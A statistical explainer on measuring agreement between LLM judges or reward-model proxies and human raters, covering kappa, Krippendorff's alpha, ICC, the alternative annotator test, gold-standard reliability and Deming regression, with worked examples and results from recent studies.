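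Vallejos conjectures that the tolerance should depend on the gold standard's standard deviation, perhaps proportionally. For rewards this seems like a mistake, because the proxy would again look better on a more varied benchmark, and the tolerance would no longer reflect how much error is acceptable for a decision. If the tolerance were 1 point in the middle row and changed in proportion to the spread of the gold scores in the other two, the probabilities would be 39%, 52% and 65%.

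### Kappa and alpha

Many judges return a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of responses that get the same label from the judge and the human. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each rater kept using each label at the same rate but assigned the labels independently. In these three invented cases, a human and a judge label 1,000 responses:

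| | Half unsafe | Few unsafe, same error rates | Few unsafe, most missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both label it safe | 460 | 874 | 910 |
| Both label it unsafe | 460 | 46 | 10 |
| Only the human labels it unsafe | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Only the judge labels it unsafe | 40 | 76 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 84% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Kappa reveals the poor performance of the judge in the last column, which misses 40 of the 50 unsafe responses despite 92% raw agreement. But kappa has a categorical version of the problem with spread. The first two columns describe the same judge, which labels 92% of safe responses and 92% of unsafe ones correctly, and its kappa drops from 0.84 to 0.50 only because unsafe responses are rarer.

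Real safety evaluations produce even more extreme cases. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same responses in English and five other languages, and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict in every language. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. These are some results for responses to requests for advice in regulated fields, or for help with automated decisions:

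| Judge and question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A: did the response refuse? | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Command-A: was the response safe? | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: was the response safe? | 80.04% | 0.58 |

Command-A gave nearly every response the same label, so its verdicts were almost certain to match. But an alpha of zero doesn't show that it is bad at recognising refusals. It labelled almost none of the responses as refusals, so the sample offers almost no evidence either way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw agreement alongside alpha, and treating cases as reliable only when both are high.

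Ordinary kappa counts a rating of 4 against 5 as the same size of disagreement as 1 against 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. With quadratic weights, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The result then equals Lin's concordance coefficient calculated on the category numbers, apart from a small-sample adjustment.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two labels. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from all the raters' labels pooled together, as if the raters were interchangeable. With squared distances, the invented proxy with its extra point has an alpha of 0.59, slightly below its concordance of 0.62.

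In *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for open-ended question answering, three judges scored 10,000 items for faithfulness. Their alpha was 0.853, above the customary threshold of 0.80. The weighted kappas for pairs of judges ranged from 0.796 to 0.880, so alpha alone does not show that one pair fell just below 0.80.

Pairing alpha with a rank correlation can help explain a low alpha. If judges rank responses alike but some are harsher, the rank correlation will be high and alpha low. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges had an alpha of only 0.42 on one metric, sensitivity to noise. The rank correlations were nearly identical to the alphas across the metrics, so the judges disagreed about which responses were better. The paper takes this match as a sign that harshness alone doesn't explain the low agreement.

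### Pass-or-fail verdicts, ties and abstentions

On pass-or-fail verdicts, reporting several coefficients can be no safer than relying on one. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient, Kendall's tau (in the version that corrects for ties), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal when both scores have only two values. For example, ranking a list of zeros and ones just replaces them with two other numbers, so Spearman's coefficient must equal Pearson's.

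Kappa equals the five identical coefficients when the judge and the human pass the same proportion of responses, and is closer to zero otherwise. Suppose a developer applies a cut-off of 7 to both scores in the invented example. Of 1,000 responses, about 57 pass on both scores, 129 pass only on the gold score, 11 only on the proxy score, and 803 fail on both. Raw agreement is 86%, the five coefficients are each 0.45, and kappa is 0.39.

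The gap of 0.06 reflects the difference in pass rates, but it is small given that the proxy passes 68 responses and the gold standard passes 186. It also doesn't show which of the two is stricter, since swapping them would leave all these coefficients unchanged. The four counts do show this, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing them, or at least precision and recall. Here, the gold standard passes 83% of the responses that the proxy passes (precision), but the proxy passes only 31% of those that the gold standard passes (recall).

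They also surveyed 24 papers on judges and similar evaluators. Their table doesn't identify any that reported several of the identical coefficients on raw pass-or-fail verdicts. The papers with several correlations mostly used graded scores, where the coefficients do differ. The survey is better evidence of another problem, that papers rarely explain how they treated ties, invalid outputs and cases where the judge declined to give a verdict.

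Those choices change the results. In Rao and Callison-Burch's worked example, a human and a judge each label 100 items as met, unmet or impossible to assess:

| Treatment of "impossible to assess" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
| Count it as unmet | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

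None of the ways of handling abstentions, ties and invalid outputs is wrong, but they answer different questions. Excluding these cases gives a coefficient that describes only the items on which both raters gave a definite judgment, and those may be the easy ones. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask researchers to report how they treated abstentions, ties and invalid outputs, and what share of the data these made up. They also ask researchers to name the type of scale and say whether a coefficient pools all criteria or averages a separate value for each.

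### A comparison of rating scales

A single coefficient is most useful when the responses stay the same and something else changes. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the absolute-agreement ICC to test whether the rating scale affects agreement between LLM judges and people. Twelve graduate students and six models each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The students waited about a week or more between scales. Raters could give fractional scores, so any score on one scale had an exact equivalent on the others.

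| Scale | ICC between human and model averages | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement overall, but the evidence for preferring it to the 0–100 scale is weak. An ICC near 0.85 from 150 items has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, and the study reports no confidence intervals. The comparison is more precise than that margin suggests because every scale was tested on the same items, but the 0.013 difference in ICC between the two scales could still easily be due to chance. The 0–100 scale also did better for two of the six models and on one of the six benchmarks.

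The low result for 0–10 is more convincing, though the judges may not be the cause. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six female students barely changed. The models' agreement with the men also fell much more than with the women. With so few raters, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale oddly could account for much of the difference.

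These ICCs compare the average of twelve people with the average of six models, so they don't describe a single judge. On the 0–5 scale, the best individual model, GPT-4o, had an ICC of 0.816 with the human average, and the worst, Mistral-7B, had 0.596.

Combining the benchmarks hides even larger differences. These are the results for each on the 0–5 scale:

| Benchmark | ICC | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
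|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench (general questions) | 0.517 | 8.5% |

The models agreed with people least on MT-Bench when agreement was measured by the ICC (0.517), but most when it was measured by the average gap (8.5%, or 0.43 points). A narrow spread of scores would explain this. The low ICC should concern a developer who needs to know which of two MT-Bench answers is better, while the small average gap is somewhat reassuring for one who needs each score to be within half a point of the human average.

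## How reliable is the gold standard itself?

When a judge model and a human rater disagree, some of the disagreement comes from the human. In the invented example, the gold score's random error has a standard deviation of 1. A developer with real ratings would have to estimate that figure, which takes more than one rating per response.

### Rating the same responses twice

A developer can estimate the random error in the ratings by asking the same person to rate the responses again a few weeks later, or by asking a second person to rate them. If both sets of ratings have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, their differences have variance 2σ², so dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 gives σ. In the invented example, the differences between the two raters have a standard deviation of 1.41, so σ is 1.41 / √2 ≈ 1.

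Asking the same person to rate the responses again usually gives a smaller estimate of error. Some of a rater's error is temporary, such as a lapse of attention, but some comes from personal reactions that she will repeat each time she sees the same response. Suppose her error variance is 1, of which 0.4 is temporary and 0.6 is personal. Her two sets of ratings would then differ with a variance of 0.8, which implies an error of 0.63 points instead of 1. The error variance of her average rating of each response would never fall below 0.6, however many times she rated it.

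Averaging k different raters divides the whole error variance by k, provided that their errors are independent. Errors they share stay the same size.

Law exams show how large a single rater's error can be. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within a point of the exam's mean. If the grades for each exam were roughly normally distributed, one grader's error would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Averaging the grades of nine graders would reduce it to about 0.6.

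### The ceiling on correlation

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from real differences between responses. In the invented example, the gold score has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from true quality, so its reliability is 0.8.

Errors in the gold standard limit how well any proxy can appear to perform. A perfect proxy, with P = T, would have a covariance of 4 with the gold score, so its correlation would be 4 / (2 × 2.24) = 0.89. In general, if the proxy's errors are independent of the gold standard's, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the gold standard's reliability.

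| Raters averaged | Error of the average | Reliability | Correlation of a perfect proxy | Correlation of the invented proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.89 |

The last column shows the same proxy throughout, so its correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.89 only because the gold standard improves. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the gold standard's reliability estimates the correlation with true quality. Here the square root is 0.89, so the estimate is 0.80 / 0.89 = 0.89, which is correct.

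A good proxy can correlate with a human rater more strongly than two human raters correlate with each other, so the correlation between raters is not a ceiling. In the invented example, two raters correlate at 4 / 5 = 0.80 because both make errors. A perfect proxy makes none, so only the rater's errors lower the correlation between them.

Similarly, even a perfect proxy would have limits of agreement of ±1.96 points when compared with one rater. A developer whose tolerance was 1.5 points could therefore never validate a proxy against that rater alone, but using the average of nine raters would narrow the perfect proxy's limits to ±0.65 points.

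### "As good as another human"

Because people disagree too, many researchers compare a proxy's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. The invented proxy's limits of agreement with a human rater match those of a second human, and so does its correlation:

| Compared with one human rater | A second human rater | The invented proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
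| Limits of agreement | ±2.77 | ±2.77 |
| Slope of the differences against the averages | 0 | −0.55 |
| Expected score for a response of quality 9 | 9 | 7.4 |

Only the last two rows show the compressed scale. Lin's concordance coefficient also differs, at 0.80 for the human and 0.71 for the proxy. A proxy can therefore score as well as another human on the usual summary statistics even when it has a bias the human lacks.

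Han and colleagues benchmarked 54 judge models against three human annotators, who each scored the same 1,994 answers. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. For each judge that had passed a correlation test, the researchers subtracted this human average from the judge's average kappa with the annotators, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the human kappas. They called a judge "human-like" if the result, z, was between −1 and 1 (23 judges) and "super-consistent" if it was above 1 (four judges).

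The cut-offs are less precise than they look. Three annotators form only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a standard deviation. The human average used in the z-scores also seems to be lower than 0.801, since a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04; according to the paper, this average varies with the judge in the group. The four super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the 0.801 for pairs of people.

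Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than individual people or ignore subtleties that people legitimately disagree about. A judge with less random error than a person should agree with people more than they agree with one another, as the perfect proxy does in the invented example. But a judge that had learned the annotators' shared biases would show the same pattern, so kappa can't distinguish the two.

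### Comparing a judge and a person on equal terms

A human baseline can mislead if the judge is scored against a more reliable gold standard than the humans are. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 managers rated ten business recommendations on four criteria. The rank correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the average of all 16 managers' ratings was 0.715. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with the experts' overall opinion more consistently than the experts agree with one another.

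Averaging the judgments of 16 managers removes most of their individual error, so the two correlations aren't comparable. If the managers were equally reliable and their rank correlations behaved like ordinary ones, a typical manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still well above 0.34, which is a fairer baseline than 0.158.

The managers' scores were also much higher on average than the judge's (4.58 versus 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5), a difference that the correlation doesn't measure.

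*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) uses a better baseline for judges of research proposals, comparing both the judge and individual reviewers with the panel's aggregated ratings. This comparison is fair only if the panel average leaves out the reviewer being tested, who would otherwise be compared partly with herself. In the invented example, a rater and the proxy each correlate at 0.84 with the average of the two other raters. If the average also includes the rater's own ratings, her correlation rises to 0.93 but the proxy's rises only to 0.86, so the proxy would wrongly appear worse than the rater at tracking quality.

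### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a formal rule for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. For numerical scores, it works like this:

1. Leave out one human rater, and average the other raters' scores for each item.
2. Count how often the judge is closer to that average than the omitted rater is, and how often the rater is closer.
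3. Test whether the judge's share of wins is high enough. It may fall short of the rater's share by a margin ε, which rewards the judge for being cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The winning rate ω is the share of raters against whom the judge succeeds, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace people.

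The test improves on comparing two correlations because it measures the judge and the omitted rater against the same gold standard, but it can still miss a proportional bias. The invented proxy, which ties with a human rater overall, would usually pass with ε = 0.15 and a few hundred responses. Yet it would beat the rater on about 60% of responses of quality 5 and only about 26% of responses of quality 1 or 9. Anyone who planned to use the proxy to find the very best responses would want to run the comparison separately on those.

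*LEXam* used this test with no margin (ε = 0) to compare judge models with three legal experts. The panel of judges won on 68% to 74% of the answers and passed against all three experts, for a winning rate of 1.00. Those percentages are about as high as possible if the three experts' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large. Even a judge that always gave the true score would then win on only 70% of the answers, because the average of two experts is noisy.

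The panel probably isn't perfect, though. The experts' average weighted kappa was only 0.49, well below their correlation of 0.70, so they seem to have differed in how harshly they marked or how much of the scale they used. A moderately harsh judge can beat both a harsh expert and a lenient one without being any better at telling good answers from bad. Judges and experts differed most on answers that the experts themselves disagreed about.

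Nagl and colleagues applied the test to 45 solutions to legal cases, each graded by three of five reviewers who didn't know where the solutions came from. With ε = 0.15, two of six judges passed the test on the human-written solutions, each with a winning rate of 0.60. The 95% confidence interval for one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions used in the test, fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. The result is promising but, as Nagl and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't establish that either judge can replace a reviewer.

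They also compared GPT-5.4-mini and the reviewers with the person who had written each case. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.00 on LLM-written ones. With only 15 LLM-written solutions, low statistical power may explain part of the drop, but the model's correlation with human grades was also lower on them (0.64 against 0.76). This is worrying because proxy reward models mostly score text written by LLMs.

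The original test assumes that all raters score the same items, but in large annotation projects they rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't become materially worse. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. A judge that passes preserves whatever the raters have in common, including any biases.

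### Research taste

People agree less often when they judge a plan whose results nobody has seen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer, and estimated human agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The model was therefore clearly worse than the human estimate and may have been little better than chance.

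The 77% depends on two sensible choices that made the gold standard more reliable. Researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only labels that the researchers had marked as "strong" in confidence. But after a discussion, the raters' errors are no longer independent, because one persuasive person can move the others. The confidence filter also removes close calls, so human agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals is probably lower than 77%.

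A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. If the commenter is right, a model could disagree with the labels and still correctly pick the better proposal. Finding out which proposal was better would require running the proposed projects.

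### Reliability statistics that describe the test set

Reliability depends on the set of responses as well as on the rater or judge. Like correlation, it rises with the spread of true quality, even if the raters' errors stay the same. The raters' error, measured in points, is therefore the better figure to carry over from one set of responses to another.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) warns about a more extreme version of this mistake. Some evaluators have begun to borrow statistics from educational testing that need only one set of scores and no gold labels. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's yes-or-no items rank the people who take it. When a judge marks responses against a checklist, the responses take the place of the people, and KR-20 is easily mistaken for the judge's reliability.

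Zhu constructed short science answers whose correct checklist verdicts were known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. The judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong on the 180 answers with usable verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A KR-20 of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the judge was unreliable, because a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same.

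The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but the errors clustered within questions and responses, which pushed it back up. More generally, in simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses differed in the share of checklist items they satisfied.

One judge with one prompt provides no variation from which to estimate the judge's own contribution. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge requires either gold labels or a deliberate change in the scoring conditions, such as rewording the prompt. Running the same prompt repeatedly measures only the randomness in the model's output. With gold labels, a developer can calculate the statistic on both sets of verdicts and, more usefully, report how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects items. Haiku's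 errors were almost all wrong acceptances. It accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, which KR-20 could not have revealed.

### When the proxy and the gold standard make the same mistakes

All the calculations above assume that the proxy and the raters err independently. Suppose instead that the proxy and all the raters share a bias toward confident prose, and that this bias accounts for a quarter of the error variance in both the proxy and the gold standard. The total errors are no larger than before, but the correlation between proxy and gold standard rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and so does the correlation between two human raters. If all the errors were shared, both correlations would be 1, although each score would still correlate with true quality at only 0.89. Adding raters wouldn't remove the shared error, and a correction for unreliability would make the proxy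 look better than it is.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for right-or-wrong labels. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and a human reviewer accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer will mark 78% of the answers as correct. A perfect judge would agree with the reviewer on only 94% of answers, while a judge that made exactly the reviewer's mistakes would agree on all of them.

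If the reviewer's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them and recover the judge's true error rates, but only if the reviewer's and judge's errors are independent of each other, conditional on the right answer. Choi and colleagues show that if the reviewer's error rates are unknown, a single label per answer generally can't determine the model's accuracy, however many answers the reviewer labels. Determining it requires repeated labels, adjudication or further assumptions.

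Shared mistakes are a particular danger when a model writes the reference answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, so a judge relying on it would have rejected the correct answer.

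They then collected human labels for 1,200 responses and compared them with the verdicts of several models of that period. Without a reference answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 for agreement with people on questions it could answer itself, and 0.21 on questions it couldn't. With a human-written reference, the scores were 0.74 and 0.72. An overall agreement figure can therefore hide failure on the hardest questions, and a reference answer written by the same model would tend to be wrong on those questions.

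Krumdick and colleagues discarded the 13% of items on which their three human annotators reached no consensus or were jointly unsure, so the agreement scores describe the judges only on items that people could settle.

The best protection against shared errors is to produce the gold-standard judgments by a different method, such as running the code or giving experts new evidence. In *DeepFact*, new evidence greatly improved the experts' accuracy.

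### When there is no single true score

Experts sometimes disagree because they want different things from a response. The model G = T + e_G doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every response has one true quality, T, and that gold ratings, G, differ from it only by random error, e_G.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged 200 actions. They agreed on 95.5% of the correctness labels, but kappa was only 0.173, because nearly all the labels were "correct" and the reviewers rarely agreed on the few exceptions. They disagreed about whether an agent is correct if it substitutes a safer action for the expected one. Because they were applying different standards rather than making random errors, averaging in a third reviewer's labels would not have resolved the disagreement. The researchers decided not to use correctness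 as a validated measure.

The reviewers also judged whether each action was equivalent to the expected one, and their labels changed one of the benchmark's findings. Under a strict automatic rule, models' results on two of its tests had a rank correlation of −0.758. Correcting the results with either reviewer's labels weakened the correlation, to −0.212 with one and −0.394 with the other. Much of the change could be noise, because each model had only 14 to 18 audited actions.

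Repeated ratings can help separate a difference in values from random error. Suppose half of a panel likes brief answers and gives a terse response 7, while the other half likes detail and gives it 3. If the raters give nearly the same scores a month later, their disagreement is stable. The average of 5 then reflects the mix of raters rather than a hidden true score, and it would fall if the developer recruited more people who liked detail. A proxy that gave the response 5 would agree perfectly with the average but be 2 points away from every rater.

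Nagl and colleagues treat legal grading as a distribution of plausible expert grades, and ask whether the proxy's grades differ from the experts' by more than the experts' grades differ from one another. This is reasonable when the developer has no reason to prefer one expert's standards. But a proxy can stay within a wide range of expert opinion while always agreeing with the same group of experts. To detect this, the developer has to measure the proxy's agreement with each group separately. The developer then has to decide whose judgment the proxy is supposed to represent.

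## How are fixed and proportional bias estimated when both scores contain error?

If a developer knew the true quality T of every response, she could fit a straight line to the proxy's scores against T and read off the intercept a and slope b. But she has only the gold scores, and their random error changes the fitted line.

### Why ordinary regression fails

Ordinary least-squares regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Its slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the score on the horizontal axis. In the invented example, with gold scores on that axis:

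slope = 2.4 / 5 = 0.48

intercept = 5 − 0.48 × 5 = 2.6

The true values are 0.6 and 2. More data wouldn't help, because these are the values that the estimates approach as the sample grows. The reason appears when we write out the two parts of the slope:

Cov(G, P) = b × Var(T)

Var(G) = Var(T) + Var(e_G)

slope = b × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e_G))

The fraction is the gold standard's reliability, 4 / 5 = 0.8, so the slope shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48. Statisticians call this attenuation or regression dilution, and *Reflection on modern methods* gives the same formula for medical measurements. Responses with very high gold scores tend to have errors that raised their scores. Those with a gold score of 9 have an average true quality of only 8.2, so their average proxy score is 2 + 0.6 × 8.2 = 6.92, compared with 7.4 for responses whose true quality is 9.

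The flatter line is still the right one for predicting a proxy score from a gold score, but it understates how strongly the proxy responds to quality.

Swapping the axes causes the opposite error. Regressing the gold scores on the proxy scores gives a slope of 2.4 / 1.8 = 1.33, which implies that the proxy rises by 1 / 1.33 = 0.75 for each gold point. So the same data make the proxy look either more or less compressed than it is, depending on which score goes on which axis.

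Attenuation also depends on the spread of true quality in the sample. Ordinary regression would give a slope of 0.30 if true quality had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.56 if it had a standard deviation of 4. A developer could easily mistake this difference for an improvement in the proxy.

*Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis* (1979) gives a rule of thumb that error in the least-squares slope becomes significant once the standard deviation of a single measurement's error exceeds 0.2 of the standard deviation of the data on the horizontal axis. For one human rater in the invented example, the ratio is 1 / 2.24 = 0.45. Averaging six raters with independent errors would lower it to 0.2, and least squares would then underestimate the slope by 4%.

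Some reported compression, including that of the human scores in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, may come from attenuation. Determining how much of it is real would require an estimate of the judge's error.

A developer who knows the gold standard's reliability can divide the observed slope by it. Here 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and the intercept becomes 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. Another approach, simulation-extrapolation, deliberately adds more noise to the gold scores. Adding error of variance 1 lowers the slope from 0.48 to 0.40, and adding variance 2 lowers it to 0.34. The developer fits a curve to this decline and extends it back to the point where the gold scores would have no error, which ideally gives 0.6.

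*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of qualitative interviews, used simulation-extrapolation because some of its measurements came from language-model judges. After the correction, relevance to the research question was still by far the most important predictor of response quality, but some other characteristics were no longer statistically significant.

### Deming regression

Deming regression attributes part of each discrepancy to error in each of the two scores. According to SimplyAgree's software guide *Errors-in-Variables Regression*, Adcock described the method in 1878, and it takes its name from a popular 1943 book by W. Edwards Deming.

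Suppose a response has a gold score of 8 and a proxy score of 5.6. The true line predicts a proxy score of 6.8 for quality 8, so ordinary regression would attribute the whole gap of 1.2 to error in the proxy. Deming regression instead estimates the true quality as the value that minimizes the two errors together, each measured relative to its usual size. That value is 7, which makes the gold score 1 point too high and the proxy score 0.6 too low, an error of one standard deviation for each.

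To do this for every response, the method needs the error ratio λ, which is the variance of the proxy's random error divided by the variance of the gold standard's. The slope is then:

b = [Var(P) − λVar(G) + √((Var(P) − λVar(G))² + 4λCov(G, P)²)] / (2Cov(G, P))

The intercept is the proxy's mean minus b times the gold standard's mean. In the invented example, λ is 0.36 / 1 = 0.36, so λVar(G) is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8. That equals Var(P), so the first two terms cancel:

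b = √(4 × 0.36 × 2.4²) / (2 × 2.4) = 2.88 / 4.8 = 0.6

a = 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2

Both values are correct. If the developer had wrongly assumed equal errors (λ = 1), she would have got a slope of 0.54 and an intercept of 2.32. These are closer to the true values than the estimates from ordinary regression, but she would still overestimate how much the proxy compresses quality.

### Why the data can't supply the error ratio

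The same scores don't contain enough information to estimate λ as well. Leonard (2011) explains why in *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship*. The model has six unknowns: the intercept, the slope, the mean and variance of true quality, and the two error variances. If everything is normally distributed, the data provide only five useful numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance.

Every row below therefore fits the invented example's scores perfectly:

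| Slope | Intercept | SD of true quality | SD of gold error | SD of proxy error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 2.60 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.80 | Infinite |
| 0.54 | 2.32 | 2.12 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a million responses, we couldn't tell which row is true. The data do rule out slopes below 0.48 or above 0.75, because they would require one of the error variances to be negative. Leonard turns this into a probability distribution for the slope, and its width doesn't shrink to zero however large the sample is.

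The lower end of the range is always r² times the upper end, where r is the correlation between the two scores. At a correlation typical of laboratory work, such as r = 0.99, the ends differ by only about 2%, so a poor guess at λ has little effect on the slope. The healthcare review discussed earlier found a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts. At that level, the upper slope is more than twice the lower one, and the choice of λ could determine whether a judge appears to stretch or compress the scale.

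Many analysts set λ to 1 when they have only one measurement from each method. Analyse-it's *Deming regression*, another software guide, warns that when the range of the data is small, doing so biases the estimates and makes their standard errors too small. For reward models, λ = 1 also has no fixed meaning when the units are arbitrary. If the developer multiplied the invented proxy's scores by 10, fitted the line with λ = 1, and converted the slope back to the original units, it would be 0.74 instead of 0.54.

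Leonard gives a real example from astronomy, where theories predict that the brightness of elliptical galaxies rises as the second, third or fourth power of the spread of their stars' speeds. On data from 40 galaxies, the two ordinary regressions give powers of 2.4 and 5.4. Regression with λ = 1 gives 5.2, but it could give any value between 2.4 and 5.4, depending on which power of the speed astronomers choose to plot.

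### Getting the ratio from repeated scores

The ratio of the two error variances has to come from information beyond a single pair of scores for each response. The software described in NCSS's *Deming Regression* requires the user to enter a known ratio or supply several measurements of each item. For the gold standard, comparing two human ratings of every response gives an error variance of 1, as in the previous section. For the proxy, the difference between the scores of two reward models trained on separate samples of preferences would have a variance of 0.72, and the error variance is half of that, 0.36. The ratio of the proxy's error variance to the gold standard's is then 0.36 / 1 = 0.36.

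The estimated slope depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. A developer who relied on reruns of the reward model would find no random error and set λ = 0, and Deming regression would then give a slope of 0.75.

In *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*, Carroll and Ruppert distinguish measurement noise from equation error, which is a departure from the line that persists every time an item is measured. For example, a judge may mark down one response on every run because of its tone. Ignoring equation error typically overcorrects for measurement error, which makes the slope too steep.

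A developer who has estimated both error variances, not just their ratio, can check for this mistake. The distance P − a − bG should have a variance of Var(e_P) + b²Var(e_G). The developer who relied on reruns would expect 0 + 0.75² × 1 = 0.56, but the actual variance is 1.01. The typical distance from her line is a third larger than she expected, so at least one score must contain error that her repeats didn't capture.

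Hawkins and Kraker (2025), in *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison*, found a large discrepancy of this kind in a comparison of two vitamin D assays. In earlier precision studies, the older assay's error variance was 12 to 31 times the newer one's. But the points missed the fitted line by about 2.5 times as much as those studies implied. Hawkins and Kraker took this as a hint that the slope of 1.105 might be too high.

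Because the two assays correlated at 0.95, uncertainty about their errors had little effect on the estimated slope. Assuming equal errors lowered the slope only to 1.086, and a rough guess that the older assay's error variance was 25 times larger gave 1.096. The same mistakes would distort the slope more with a typical judge.

### When the error changes along the scale

The basic Deming formula assumes that each score is equally noisy at every level of quality, but the error in laboratory assays often grows with concentration. Weighted Deming regression gives less weight to distances in the noisier part of the scale. For each response, it divides the squared error in the gold score by the gold standard's error variance at that level, does the same for the proxy, and finds the line that minimizes the total. When the variances are unknown, the full likelihood also includes a term that prevents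 the fit from being improved simply by inflating them.

The usual version comes from the clinical chemist Kristian Linnet and assumes that error is proportional to the amount measured. Hawkins and Kraker show that it works well when the true line is close to P = G but not when it is far away. In their 10,000 simulated samples of 120 items, with a slope of 1.5, an intercept of 2 and errors of 20%, the typical error in Linnet's slope was 0.24, compared with 0.09 for a method that weights each score by its own error.

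The method allows the error variance to have both a constant part and a part that grows along the scale. The fitted line depends only on the shape of the two variances and their ratio, so an error variance that is wrong by the same factor everywhere does not affect it. In simulations based on real assays, using a slightly wrong formula for the shape made almost no difference.

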